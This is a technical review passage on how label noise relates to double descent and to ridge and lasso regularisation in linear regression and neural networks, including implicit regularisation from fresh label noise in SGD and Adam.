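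Two other papers keep model size as the explanation but measure it differently. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) replaces the number of parameters with an effective number, which reflects how a fitted model uses its training labels to make predictions. The test errors of trees, boosting and linear regression on random features no longer show double descent when plotted against the effective number for new inputs. *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) uses a similar measure and finds two U-shaped curves over a comparable range of complexity, one for least squares and one for the minimum-norm estimator. It recommends treating the two as different procedures.

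These papers disagree with Ullah and Welsh less than it seems. Shrinkage makes predictions depend less on the training labels, which lowers the effective number of parameters, so "more shrinkage" and "a smaller effective model" largely describe the same change.

### Large errors in the labels

Ullah and Welsh added noise in columns and rows but did not vary the label error separately. Werner (2026) did vary it, using very large errors, in *Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data*. Each training set had 50 examples and 20 real predictors, and the models used between 5 and 5,000 predictors. Werner added 100 to 10%, 25% or 50% of the training labels, kept the test data clean, and ran each simulation 500 times.

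With clean labels and a strong signal, the error was lowest at 20 predictors, peaked at 50 and then fell to a nearly constant level above that minimum. With shifted labels, the error rose all the way to the peak, without a first descent, and then kept falling up to 5,000 predictors, where Werner found it comparable to the error with clean labels.

Werner calls this a surprising robustness. But the error with clean labels is itself poor at 5,000 predictors, as the earlier formula shows. Take normally distributed coefficients with an expected squared length of 20 and an error variance of 4, which corresponds to Werner's strongest signal. A shift vector c, which holds the amount added to each label, increases the expected test error by

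- (‖c‖²/n) × p/(n − p − 1) below the threshold;
- ‖c‖²/(p − n − 1) above it.

Shifting 5 of the 50 labels by 100 gives ‖c‖² = 50,000, and shifting 25 of them gives 250,000. The expected test errors are:

| Predictors | Clean labels | 10% shifted | 50% shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.8 | 696 | 3,455 |
| 60 | 29.6 | 5,585 | 27,807 |
| 500 | 22.4 | 134 | 579 |
| 5,000 | 23.8 | 34 | 74 |

Predicting zero everywhere gives an error of 24. At 5,000 predictors, the model trained on clean labels is barely better than that, because its average coefficients are only 1% of the true ones. The models trained on shifted labels are worse. Their errors look close to the clean-label error only because the peak is so much higher, and none of these models has learned much.

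The added error also grows with the square of the shift. In further runs with 200 examples, Werner compared shifts of 100 and 10,000. At 4,000 predictors with 10% of the labels shifted, the formula gives an added error of about 53 for the smaller shift and about 526,000 for the larger one. Werner found that the larger shift produced curves of similar shape with much larger values.

The near-recovery disappeared when the inputs had mean 5 instead of 0. After the peak, the error with shifted labels stayed around its level for small models. Werner does not derive the reason, but it follows from the geometry. The shifts all have the same sign, so they raise the average label by 10 when 10% of the labels are shifted and by 50 when half are. With inputs of mean 5, the model can raise all its predictions at once by putting a tiny coefficient on every predictor. This adds little to the norm of the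 coefficients, so the minimum-norm estimator does it, and every test prediction is then too high by about 10 or 50. That adds about 100 or 2,500 to the squared error, however many predictors there are.

Werner's minimum-norm model could not do this, because its inputs had mean zero and it had no intercept. Hastie and colleagues note that an intercept can compensate for inputs with a non-zero mean. An intercept would not help here, because it would absorb the average shift in the labels.

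### Robust losses in the same experiment

Werner compared the minimum-norm estimator with four methods designed for contaminated data. The Huber loss grows linearly instead of quadratically for large errors, and the Tukey loss stops growing. Sparse least trimmed squares fits only the half of the examples with the smallest errors. RRBoost is a robust form of boosting, which builds a model in many small steps. Werner also used the last two methods to select examples that seemed clean, then fitted a minimum-norm model to them.

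For very large models, the minimum-norm estimator had the lowest error. Huber regression also showed a second descent, but its error at 5,000 predictors increased with the share of shifted labels. The Tukey loss, trimmed squares and RRBoost showed no double descent.

This is not evidence against robust methods in general. When only 10% of the labels were shifted and the signal was strong, Huber regression was still at its best with 20 predictors. A fair comparison would use each method at its best model size. Even with clean labels, the minimum-norm estimator at 5,000 predictors does hardly better than predicting zero.

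The comparison also depends on the algorithm. Once a model can fit every label exactly, an exact fit minimises both the Huber loss and the squared loss, so the loss alone no longer protects against wrong labels. Werner fitted the Huber models by gradient descent with at most 100 steps. Fits near the threshold used all 100, so some had probably not converged.

With half the labels shifted, trimmed squares had an error of around 5,000 at every model size. We would expect this if the method fitted the shifted half of the data as often as the clean half. Its predictions would then be 100 too high in half of the simulations, giving a squared error of about 10,000 in those and a small error in the rest, which averages to about 5,000. No method can identify the correct half without further information.

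### Regularisation or dilution?

The fall in Werner's error curves could mean that the label noise regularises the model, or that the label noise only does harm but a model with many predictors dilutes it. To fit one label that is wrong by 100, the minimum-norm estimator adds a multiple of that example's inputs to the coefficients. With 5,000 independent predictors, the inputs of a new example are almost perpendicular to those of the mislabelled one, so the effect is diluted and a typical new prediction moves by only 100/√5,000, or about 1.4. Five such labels typically move it by about 3.2, and the square of that is the added error of 10 in the table.

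If the noise regularised the model, more noise should lower the error or shorten the coefficient vector at some fixed model size. Werner found higher errors with contaminated labels than with clean ones. The coefficient vector gets longer as well. Hastie and colleagues derive its squared length for large n and p, and above the threshold it is approximately

‖β‖² n/p + σ² n/(p − n).

Both terms fall as p grows, but the second rises with the label noise at every model size. The evidence therefore favours dilution.

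*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* finds the same thing in classification. It compares five methods that fit 4,096 training labels almost perfectly, including the wrong ones, which make up 15% on average. The extra error this noise causes on new data ranges from 0.1 to 13.1 percentage points. It is 0.5 points for a random forest and 13.1 for a single full-depth decision tree. The label noise is the same for all five methods, so the differences must come from how each method uses it when predicting.

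When the inputs are independent, the model dilutes the correct part of the labels as well as the noise, so the error returns to that of predicting zero. This loss of signal can be much smaller when the inputs are correlated. Hastie and colleagues study inputs that are all noisy measurements of a few hidden variables, with labels that depend on those variables. Each new column then adds information about the hidden variables, and the error can keep falling as the model grows.

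### An experiment to separate the two readings

A reader can test the two readings with a short simulation. Generate 100 training examples with p independent standard normal inputs, for p = 50, 95, 200 and 400. Give every input the true coefficient 1/√p, so that the squared length is always 1, and add label error of variance 0.25. Then fit the same data in five ways:

- **Baseline:** least squares or, above the threshold, the minimum-norm estimator.
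- **Label noise:** the same estimators after adding further error of variance 1 to the labels, drawn once.
- **Ridge:** a penalty of λ = p/4, which is the best value for these data.
- **Input noise:** least squares on 100 noisy copies of each example, with noise of variance p/400 in every input and the labels unchanged.
- **Noise predictors:** the minimum-norm estimator after adding 5,000 noise predictors of variance p/20,000.

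The last two settings match the ridge penalty under the conversions from the previous section. The quantities to measure for each fit are the squared length of the coefficients on the real inputs and the error on noise-free test labels, both averaged over about 1,000 repetitions. The length should exclude the coefficients on the noise predictors, which can be large when those predictors have a small variance.

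The table gives the expected test error, with the squared coefficient length in brackets. The first two rows come from exact formulas, and the ridge row comes from an approximation for large n and p.

| Method | p = 50 | p = 95 | p = 200 | p = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.26 (1.26) | 5.94 (6.94) | 0.75 (0.75) | 0.83 (0.33) |
| Label noise | 1.28 (2.28) | 29.69 (30.69) | 1.76 (1.76) | 1.17 (0.67) |
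| Ridge | 0.18 (0.82) | 0.37 (0.63) | 0.64 (0.36) | 0.81 (0.19) |
| Input noise | close to ridge | close to ridge | close to ridge | close to ridge |
| Noise predictors | close to ridge | close to ridge | close to ridge | close to ridge |

The formulas predict that label noise gives longer coefficient vectors and higher error than the baseline at every model size, whereas a ridge penalty would shorten the vectors and lower the error at p = 95. The error that label noise adds falls from 1.01 at p = 200 to 0.33 at p = 400. This drop is due to dilution, since only the number of predictors has changed.

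The error in the label noise row falls from 29.69 to 1.17 as the model grows, but the baseline error falls too, so the drop alone is not evidence that the noise helps. At p = 400, the model with label noise is still worse than predicting zero, which has an error of 1.

The added label noise must have mean zero, or the experiment will partly measure an average shift, as Werner's did. Results for model sizes within a few columns of 100 need care because the averages there converge very slowly or not at all. A single noisy copy of the inputs is not enough to remove the peak.

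All the inputs have equal variance in this version, so it cannot distinguish ridge from shrinkage by the same proportion in every direction. Giving half the inputs a variance of 4 and the other half 0.25 would distinguish them, because ridge shrinks the coefficients on the low-variance inputs much more.

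## What does label noise do to double descent in neural networks?

Wrong labels that stay fixed throughout training make double descent stronger in neural networks. They raise the peak in test error by increasing variance, whereas a ridge penalty reduces variance. With enough wrong labels, test error can start rising again as networks become very wide. In networks too small to memorise their training labels, however, wrong labels sometimes lower the test error.

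### More wrong labels, a higher peak

The best-known experiments are in *Deep Double Descent* (2019), where Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with wrong labels on up to 20% of the training images. They drew the wrong labels at random once and kept them throughout training. They trained one of their networks, an 18-layer classifier called ResNet18, for 4,000 passes through the data at many widths up to the standard 64. The width sets the number of filters in each layer.

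When ResNet18 was trained on CIFAR-10 with the original labels, its test error levelled off around the interpolation threshold before falling again. Wrong labels turned this plateau into a peak, which became more prominent as the share of wrong labels rose. On CIFAR-100, the test error peaked even with the original labels. The test error of Transformers trained to translate also peaked without added label noise. Double descent can therefore occur in neural networks without added label noise, as it can in linear regression.

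Most of these runs had no weight decay or dropout, yet fixed wrong labels did harm near the threshold. They should have helped there if they could stand in for a missing penalty. A smaller, five-layer network trained with weight decay and 20% wrong labels still showed double descent, so that amount of weight decay was not enough to remove it.

Wrong labels also moved the peak towards wider networks. They make the training data harder to fit exactly by adding more to memorise. The shift may look like the effect of a penalty, which also makes an exact fit harder, but does so by restricting the weights.

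Nakkiran and colleagues think that adding wrong labels is one way of making the true relation harder for the model to represent, and that noise is not the fundamental cause of the peak. If the wrong labels came from a deterministic rule too complicated for the network to discover, they would contain no randomness, but training would go exactly as before. This view fits the linear formula for double descent, in which the contribution of omitted inputs counts as if it were label error.

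*Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) also found that label noise gives a higher peak at larger model sizes, but it stresses that not every combination of network and task has a peak. Noise rates are not always comparable across such papers, because the definitions differ. Nakkiran and colleagues drew the noisy labels only from the incorrect classes, so a rate of 20% means 20% wrong labels. Several later papers draw them from all the classes, so with ten classes the same rate leaves 18% of the labels wrong.

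### The peak comes from variance

A higher peak could come from bias or from variance. Yang, Yu and colleagues measured the two separately in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020). They split CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images in half and trained the same 34-layer network on each half. They estimated the variance as half the squared difference between the two networks' predictions, then subtracted it from the total error to get the squared bias. They did this for three random splits at each network width from 2 to 64.

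With the original labels, bias fell steadily as the network got wider, while variance rose and then fell. Bias was much larger than variance, so the total error fell with each increase in width and there was no double descent. When Yang and colleagues replaced some of the labels with random classes, the variance grew enough to produce a peak in the total error.

Their theoretical model shows how variance can peak without causing a peak in total error. The model is a linear network with d inputs, p hidden units and a random first layer, trained with a very small ridge penalty on a very large training set. If h = p/d is at most 1, the squared bias is (1 − h)² and the variance is h(1 − h). The variance is highest at h = 0.5, where both terms are 0.25, but their sum is 1 − h, which falls steadily as h increases.

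Fixed wrong labels therefore had the opposite effect on variance to a ridge penalty, even in networks that already had weight decay.

### Two peaks in noisy regression

In these classifiers, variance comes from the random initial weights and the choice of training images as well as from wrong labels. d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli (2020), in *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting*, separated these sources in regression with additive label noise. They varied the number of training examples, n, for networks of a given size. In ordinary linear regression the number of parameters, p, equals the number of inputs, d, so a peak at n = p is also at n = d. A network can have far more parameters than inputs, so the two peaks can be told apart.

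In the random-feature model, test error had one peak when noise was moderate. A second peak appeared when the noise variance was five times the variance of the true signal. Trained three-layer networks with 196 inputs behaved similarly.

| | Peak at n = d | Peak at n = p |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Label noise alone | Label noise and random initial weights |
| With noise-free labels | Disappears | Remains |
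| With a ridge penalty, or averaging over ten networks | Hardly changes | Becomes much lower |
| During training | Forms early | Forms late |

According to d'Ascoli and colleagues, a ridge penalty has so little effect on the peak that comes from label noise alone because the network's nonlinearity already regularises that peak. Each random feature is the sum of a linear function of the inputs and a nonlinear remainder, which behaves like independent random error in the features. This error acts as a ridge penalty, as input noise does in linear regression.

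If there are many more features than examples, the penalty λ on the coefficients of the original inputs is about d(1 − r)/r, where r is the share of the features' mean square that comes from their linear part. For tanh, a common S-shaped activation function, r is about 0.92, so λ is about 0.09d.

This is a weak penalty for such noisy labels. The earlier formula for the best penalty, λ = pσ²/‖β‖², gives 5d when the noise has five times the variance of the signal. An explicit penalty of the size they used for their main random-feature results adds only about 0.3d at this peak. Their experiments therefore show that weak regularisation leaves the peak in place, but they don't show whether a stronger ridge penalty would remove it.

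### Double descent over training time

Test error can also fall, rise and fall again while a single network trains. Nakkiran and colleagues saw this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 when some labels were wrong. Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, measured how much label noise is needed to produce this pattern. They trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 at widths from 4 to 92, gave random labels to between 0 and 10% of the images, and averaged the results over ten runs.

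With the original labels, test error fell throughout training at every width. At the standard width of 64, 2.5% random labels produced a small bump in test error, about as large as its ordinary fluctuations. Up to 5%, the error still reached its lowest value at the end of training. At 10%, the first minimum was the lowest, so stopping early was better. Networks of width 4 and 32 had little or no bump at any noise level.

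In these experiments, early stopping was unnecessary with clean labels and became necessary as the noise increased. This is the opposite of what would happen if wrong labels acted as a penalty, because a penalty would limit overfitting and make early stopping less important.

Stephenson and Lee suggest that the second descent comes from features that are informative but slow to learn. Their linear model, in which label noise affects only the directions learned quickly, reproduces the pattern. They chose the noise to have this property, so the match does not confirm that real label noise has it.

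Two further experiments give more direct evidence. Reducing the images to their 100 largest principal components, which hold 90% of the variance, removed the bump but lowered accuracy. This fits the idea that the discarded detail was useful and slow to learn. Replacing the last layer's weights with an estimate of the values they would eventually reach in training also removed the bump, at every noise level up to 40%. Whenever some labels were wrong, it also gave a lower test error than ordinary training. The temporary rise in error therefore seems to depend heavily on the last layer.

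### The final ascent

Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, found that with enough label noise, the test loss eventually rises again after the second descent as networks get wider, so a network of intermediate width does best. They call this rise the final ascent. The table lists some of their results for two-layer networks on MNIST and 34-layer networks on CIFAR-10.

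| Training images | Loss | Wrong labels | Weight decay | Final ascent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 from MNIST | Squared error | 60%, random | 0.001 | Yes |
| 30,000 from MNIST | Squared error | 60%, random | 0.001 | No |
| 10,000 from CIFAR-10 | Squared error | 20%, random | 0.0005 | No |
| 10,000 from CIFAR-10 | Squared error | 20%, random | 0.001 | Yes |
| 10,000 from CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 60%, random | 0.001 | No |
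| 50,000 from CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 40%, random | 0.0005 | No |
| 50,000 from CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 30%, similar classes | 0.0005 | Yes |

In the last row, the label noise mixes up similar classes, such as deer and horses, which is closer to how people mislabel images. The final ascent is more likely with less data, but the noise rate alone does not predict it. With 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, it appeared at 20% noise under squared error but not at 60% under cross-entropy.

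The surprising result is that doubling the weight decay produced a final ascent where there had been none. Xue and colleagues explain this with the same linear network that Yang and colleagues used, adding label noise of variance σ². Let ν = σ²d/n be the amount of noise relative to the sample size, and λ₀ = λd/n the ridge penalty on the same scale. For a wide network with many examples per input, the expected test error is then approximately

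(λ₀² + νh²)/(h + λ₀)²,

where h is again the number of hidden units per input. This is the error of ridge regression in a single direction, with h in the place of s². The first term in the numerator comes from bias and the second from label noise. Their exact formulas also cover narrow networks and give these errors:

| Hidden units per input (h) | No noise, λ₀ = 0.1 | ν = 0.5, λ₀ = 0.1 | ν = 0.5, λ₀ = 1 |
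|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The late rise occurs because a fixed penalty λ constrains the function less as the network gets wider. With more hidden units, smaller second-layer weights can produce the same function, and they incur a smaller penalty. In the limit of infinite width the penalty has no effect, and the error in both noisy columns reaches the least-squares value of 0.50. The stronger penalty lowers the minimum from about 0.42 to 0.36, so the error then rises further to reach 0.50.

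"Stronger regularisation makes the final ascent worse" therefore means that choosing too wide a network increases the error more when the penalty is stronger. The error itself is still lower with the stronger penalty at every width in the table from h = 2 upwards. Letting λ₀ grow in proportion to the width would remove the late rise in this model.

The final ascent is consistent with the earlier finding that larger models dilute label noise, because dilution requires new independent predictors and the hidden units in this linear network only recombine the d inputs. Simulations by Xue and colleagues with 100 inputs and 10,000 hidden units confirm this. Per unit of label noise, the added variance was 1.0 with 50 examples, 1.0 with 200 and 0.33 with 400. The earlier formulas for ordinary regression on 100 inputs give 1.02, 1.01 and 0.33.

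With 100 examples, the threshold for 100 inputs, raising the penalty from λ = 0.01 to λ = 0.2 cut the added variance by almost four fifths, from 50.2 to 10.5. More noise would have raised both figures in proportion.

How far this explains real networks is uncertain, because their hidden units are nonlinear and can add new directions, and weight decay affects all the layers. But the CIFAR-10 measurements show the same change in variance. With little noise, variance rises and then falls as the network gets wider. With more noise, it rises again at the largest widths.

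Xue and colleagues also studied the complexity of the functions learned by networks that classify images as dogs or aeroplanes. For each network, they took the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input and multiplied these factors together. The product is an upper limit on how steep the learned function can be. As the networks got wider, it fell when the labels were correct but rose when 40% of them were wrong. If the wrong labels had acted as a penalty on the weights, we would expect them to keep the product small.

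Label noise and a ridge penalty are therefore poor substitutes for each other. When the linear network is wide, the best λ₀ is about νh, so it grows with the label noise, as it does in linear regression.

### What wide networks do with wrong labels

Beyond the threshold, a network's test error can fall even though the network has memorised every wrong label. To find out why, Gu, Zheng and Aste (2023), in *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent*, examined the features of the last hidden layer. For each mislabelled training image, they found the correctly labelled images with the most similar features and took a majority vote of their labels. Beyond the threshold, this vote gave the true class more often as the network got wider, and its accuracy closely followed the network's accuracy on new images.

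A mislabelled cat is surrounded by correctly labelled cats, and the network treats it as an isolated exception. This has a similar effect to dilution in linear regression. The evidence is a correlation, though, and both accuracies could improve because wider networks learn better features.

*The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues, 2025) compares the features of networks trained with and without wrong labels. The researchers trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST images and convolutional networks on all of CIFAR-10. To calculate their measure, information imbalance, they found each image's nearest neighbour under one set of features and checked how near it was under the other. The imbalance is close to 0 if the first set predicts the distances in the second and close to 1 if it does not. Features learned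 without wrong labels are more informative if they predict those learned with wrong labels better than the reverse.

In very wide networks, hidden features trained with moderate label noise were nearly equivalent to those trained without it. The damage occurred between the hidden features and the final outputs, where information imbalance rose with the share of wrong labels. This agrees with Stephenson and Lee's finding about the last layer. But enough wrong labels can also damage the hidden features. When Umar and colleagues trained networks on entirely random labels, the resulting features were worse for classifying new digits than features from random, untrained weights.

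Fixed wrong labels usually do harm, but the same experiments show the main exception. Below the interpolation threshold, networks trained on MNIST with some wrong labels had lower error on clean test images than networks trained with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, the noise made no significant difference at these sizes. On both datasets, the small networks' features were slightly more informative when some labels were wrong.

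Umar and colleagues suggest that noise helps train small networks by smoothing their rough loss surface. They did not test this, and the work they cite is about randomness in the training steps rather than fixed errors in the labels. Noise may also help because, as described earlier for cross-entropy, wrong labels keep a model that is too small to memorise them from becoming overconfident.

For networks below the threshold, the MNIST result supports the weak form of the claim, that label noise can sometimes reduce overfitting. It does not show that the noise acts like a ridge penalty, because the experiment did not compare it with weight decay. The benefit also disappeared in larger networks. Near the threshold, where a penalty would be most useful, more wrong labels again produced a higher peak.

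## How can fresh label noise at every training step regularise a neural network?

Fresh label noise can regularise a neural network because the noise changes before the network can fit it. Each new set of errors moves the weights away from an exact fit, and the curvature of the training loss turns these random movements into a slow drift towards flatter solutions, where the loss rises less steeply as the weights change. In the smallest two-layer network, this drift amounts to a ridge penalty on the weights, but it does not occur in linear regression.

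### How jitter becomes a drift

Let θ be the weights of a network, f_i its prediction for training example i, and g_i the gradient of that prediction with respect to the weights. The clean training loss is

L(θ) = (1/2n) × (sum of (f_i − y_i)² over the n examples).

At each step, stochastic gradient descent picks an example, adds a new error ε with mean zero and variance τ² to its label, and changes the weights by

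−η(f_i − y_i − ε)g_i,

where η is the learning rate. Suppose the network already fits the clean labels exactly. Without noise, training would stop. With noise, the weights keep moving by ηεg_i.

The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of L, describes how steeply the loss rises around this point. At an exact fit it equals the average of g_i g_i' over the examples, because the rest of it contains the factor f_i − y_i, which is zero. Take a direction in which the curvature is h. Each noisy step adds η²τ²h to the variance of the weights along that direction. The slope of the loss pulls the weights back, which removes a share of about 2ηh of the variance already there. The two effects balance when the variance is

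η²τ²h/(2ηh) = ητ²/2.

Steeper directions receive more noise but also pull the parameters back harder. These effects cancel, so the parameters spread equally far in steep and shallow directions. *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) identified this equal spread as crucial to the regularising effect.

Now average the clean loss over the jitter. A direction with curvature h contributes half of h times the variance, so the average is

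L(θ) + (ητ²/4) × trace(H).

The trace is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. Because the jitter has the same variance at every exact fit, the average training step follows the gradient of this expression. Moving from one exact fit to another does not change L, so the gradient of L does not oppose the small push from the second term, which builds up over many steps. With batches of b examples, the penalty is b times smaller.

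The drift is slow because the penalty contains one factor of the learning rate η and each step contributes another. The weights therefore need a number of steps proportional to 1/η² to move far, so halving η quadruples that number.

The errors must also be new at each step, because the movement stops once a network has fitted a fixed set of noisy labels.

### The smallest example

Consider the network f(x) = uvx, with one weight in each layer, and a single training example. The second derivatives of ½(uvx − y)² with respect to u and v are v²x² and u²x², so the trace is x²(u² + v²) and the penalty is

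(ητ²x²/4)(u² + v²).

This is a ridge penalty on the two weights. Its strength is λ = ητ²x²/2 in the earlier notation for ridge regression, where the squared error has no factor of ½.

In this network we can check the drift without any approximation. Write e = uvx − y − ε for the error on the noisy label. One step replaces u by u − ηevx and v by v − ηeux. Squaring both and subtracting gives

new (u² − v²) = (1 − η²x²e²) × old (u² − v²).

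When the steps are small, any error, positive or negative, shrinks the imbalance between the weights. Without label noise, the error is zero at an exact fit, so the imbalance stops shrinking.

For example, suppose x = 1 and y = 2, and training starts from the exact fit u = 4, v = 0.5. With η = 0.01 and τ² = 1, each step removes about one ten-thousandth of the imbalance. After 10,000 steps the weights are on average about 2.5 and 0.8. After 50,000 steps both are about 1.4, and the trace has fallen from 16.25 to about 4.

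The predictions have hardly changed, because the product w = uv was 2 at the start and averages about 1.995 at the end. To see where the small reduction comes from, write the penalty in terms of w. Since

u² + v² = (|u| − |v|)² + 2|w|,

the smallest penalty for a given w is proportional to |w|. A penalty on absolute values is called the lasso. It subtracts a fixed amount from a coefficient, here ητ²/2 = 0.005, whereas ridge removes a fixed proportion.

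### When the drift changes the predictions

With more inputs than examples, many functions fit the data exactly, so the penalty can matter a great deal. In a diagonal linear network, each input x_j has its own pair of weights, u_j and v_j, and the output is the sum of u_j v_j x_j. The network can represent only linear functions, with coefficients w_j = u_j v_j, but its output is not linear in the weights. The smallest trace for given coefficients is twice the sum of m_j|w_j|, where m_j is the mean square of input j.

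Suppose there are three inputs and two training examples. The first example has inputs (1, 0, 0.6) and label 0.6, and the second has inputs (0, 1, 0.8) and label 0.8. All three inputs have the same mean square across the two examples.

| Exact fit | Coefficients | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm estimator | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Smallest sum of absolute values | 0, 0, 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

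Ridge regression with a very small λ gives the first solution, while a diagonal linear network trained with fresh label noise and a small learning rate drifts to the second. If only the third input affects the label, the second solution is the true relation. If the true coefficients are instead 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the training data are exactly the same, but the drift moves the network away from the true coefficients. The noise therefore helps when the true relation is sparse, meaning few coefficients differ from zero.

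Weight decay on u and v would also favour the sparse solution, since it penalises u² + v² directly. So in this network, fresh label noise acts like a ridge penalty on the weights, which has the same effect on the function as the lasso.

Label noise penalises coefficients in the same way as weight decay only when the network has two layers. If each coefficient w is a product of k weights, the smallest trace for a given w is proportional to |w|^(2 − 2/k), while the smallest sum of squared weights is proportional to |w|^(2/k). These exponents are equal only at k = 2. With three layers, label noise penalises |w|^(4/3), which no longer favours coefficients of exactly zero, while weight decay penalises |w|^(2/3), which favours them more strongly than the lasso does. As k grows, the exponent for label noise approaches 2, the exponent in ridge regression.

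### Why there is no drift in linear regression

When k = 1, the model is linear regression and the exponent for label noise is zero, so the penalty is constant. The trace of the Hessian is the average squared length of the training inputs, which does not depend on the coefficients. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2020) also note in *Shape Matters* that the effect would not appear in linear regression.

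The remaining jitter raises the test error. For example, if there are 50 standard normal inputs, many more examples than inputs, and noise of variance 1, training on one example per step at a learning rate of 0.001 makes each coefficient fluctuate with a variance of about 0.0005. This adds about 0.025 to the test error until the analyst lowers the learning rate.

The same reasoning applies to any model that is linear in its trained weights, including the random-feature models from the double descent experiments. Blanc and colleagues report that the effect does not occur, in theory or in practice, in ReLU networks with a single trained layer.

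An calculated in 1996 that label noise adds only a constant to the objective, but this calculation averages over the noise while holding the weights fixed. During training, the weights at each step still carry traces of earlier errors, and the drift comes from how curvature acts on those traces. Blanc and colleagues say that An's analysis was not detailed enough to reveal this second-order effect.

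### What the main theorems prove

Blanc and colleagues proved that the drift exists near an exact fit. Their theorem covers networks of any width and depth with smooth activation functions, trained on squared error with a small learning rate η. If the weights can lower the trace while keeping the exact fit, they move a distance of order η^0.4 within η^(−1.6) steps, and the trace falls by a similar amount. At η = 0.001, this means about 63,000 steps and a distance of 0.06 times some constant. Damian and colleagues point out that a movement this small cannot affect the model's predictions.

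In experiments that went well beyond their theorem, Blanc and colleagues fitted a two-layer ReLU network to 12 points on a curve. Without noise, each initialisation led to a different wiggly function through the points. With fresh label noise, the network first fitted the points and then, far more slowly, straightened the curve between them. In one run, the fitted curve's final length was about 4.3, compared with 5.2 without noise.

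In another experiment they reconstructed a 100-by-100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 random linear measurements by writing it as UU' and training U. Training error went to zero with and without noise, but test error went to zero only with noise. The penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared entries of U, so it is again ridge on the weights. That sum equals the nuclear norm of UU' (the sum of its singular values), and penalising it favours low rank much as the lasso favours sparse coefficients.

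HaoChen and colleagues followed training all the way to the solution, but only for one special model. Each coefficient is the square of a weight, the inputs are independent standard normal variables, and the labels contain no error before noise is added in training. Only r of the d true coefficients are nonzero. They proved that training with label noise recovers the true coefficients from an arbitrarily large starting point with about r² examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. They acknowledge that an explicit lasso needs only about r examples.

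Their proof requires very large errors and a learning rate that falls in three stages. With 100 inputs and starting weights of 1, the errors must be at least of order 10,000, again ignoring logarithmic factors. At this scale, both curvature and uneven noise cause the drift. Small weights receive less noise than large ones because the gradient of a squared weight is proportional to the weight.

HaoChen and colleagues illustrate this with a random walk that multiplies a weight by 1 + η or 1 − η with equal probability. At η = 0.5, the average stays at its starting value of 1, but a typical weight after 50 steps is below 0.001, because one increase and one decrease together multiply it by 0.75. Small weights get trapped near zero. Normally distributed noise of constant size, added directly to the weights, does not have this effect. They prove that, in their model, the weights do not settle into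 a stable distribution under such noise when there are at most a third as many examples as inputs.

They found a similar contrast when training VGG19, a 19-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-100 with large batches. Label noise improved the validation error by around 15%, which matched training with small batches. Noise of constant size with a tuned variance improved it by around 2%.

Damian and colleagues removed the restriction to one model. They assume squared error, a smooth network that can fit the data exactly, a starting point close to an exact fit, and a mild condition that rules out regions where the loss is extremely flat but not at its minimum. With a constant learning rate, the weights then come close to a point where the gradient of the penalised loss is almost zero. The number of steps this takes grows only polynomially with the required precision. That point may not be the flattest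 solution.

Their penalty also holds for large learning rates. A direction with curvature h contributes

−(1/2η) log(1 − ηh/2)

in place of h/4. The two are nearly equal when ηh is small. At ηh = 1 the exact term is 1.4 times as large, and at ηh = 1.9, close to the value of 2 where training becomes unstable, it is more than three times as large. High learning rates therefore penalise the steepest directions disproportionately. Momentum, which adds a share of the previous step to each new one, multiplies the penalty by ten at its usual setting of 0.9.

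Damian and colleagues tested whether label noise can improve a network that has already overfitted. They trained two ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 until both fitted the training images perfectly but classified new ones poorly. One had a test accuracy of 76%. The other, which they had first trained on random labels, had 48%. They then continued training both with 20% of the labels flipped afresh at each step. The first network matched the accuracy of ordinary small-batch training from a random start, and the second came within 1% of it. Test accuracy rose as the trace fell.

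Li, Wang and Arora described the whole path in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021). Earlier proofs could not follow the weights for the roughly 1/η² steps that the drift takes at learning rate η. Theirs does so in the limit of small learning rates, assuming that the weights that fit the training data exactly form a smooth surface. According to *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (Li, Wen and Lyu, 2025), the path is random for general gradient noise but deterministic for label noise. With label noise, a diagonal linear network can recover r nonzero coefficients out of d from a number of examples proportional to r log d, close to what the lasso needs.

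Pillaud-Vivien, Reygner and Flammarion studied the same family of models in 2022, in *Label noise (stochastic) gradient descent implicitly solves the Lasso for quadratic parametrisation*. "Quadratic" means that the model builds its coefficients from squares of the weights, so the lasso result does not apply to networks in general. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, credit the 2022 paper and *Shape Matters* with proving that label noise helps to recover a sparse true relation.

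### Adam leads to a different penalty

All these theorems are about stochastic gradient descent, but most large models are trained with Adam, which divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the typical size of that weight's gradient. Li and colleagues worked out how this affects the drift.

Let h_j be the j-th diagonal entry of the Hessian. At an exact fit, label noise gives weight j a gradient with mean square τ²h_j, so Adam divides its step by about τ√h_j. This reduces the jitter of weights with high curvature. The drift then weights the gradient of each h_j by 1/√h_j, and since the gradient of √h_j is the gradient of h_j divided by 2√h_j, the penalty becomes proportional to

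√h_1 + √h_2 + … ,

where stochastic gradient descent penalises the plain sum h_1 + h_2 + … .

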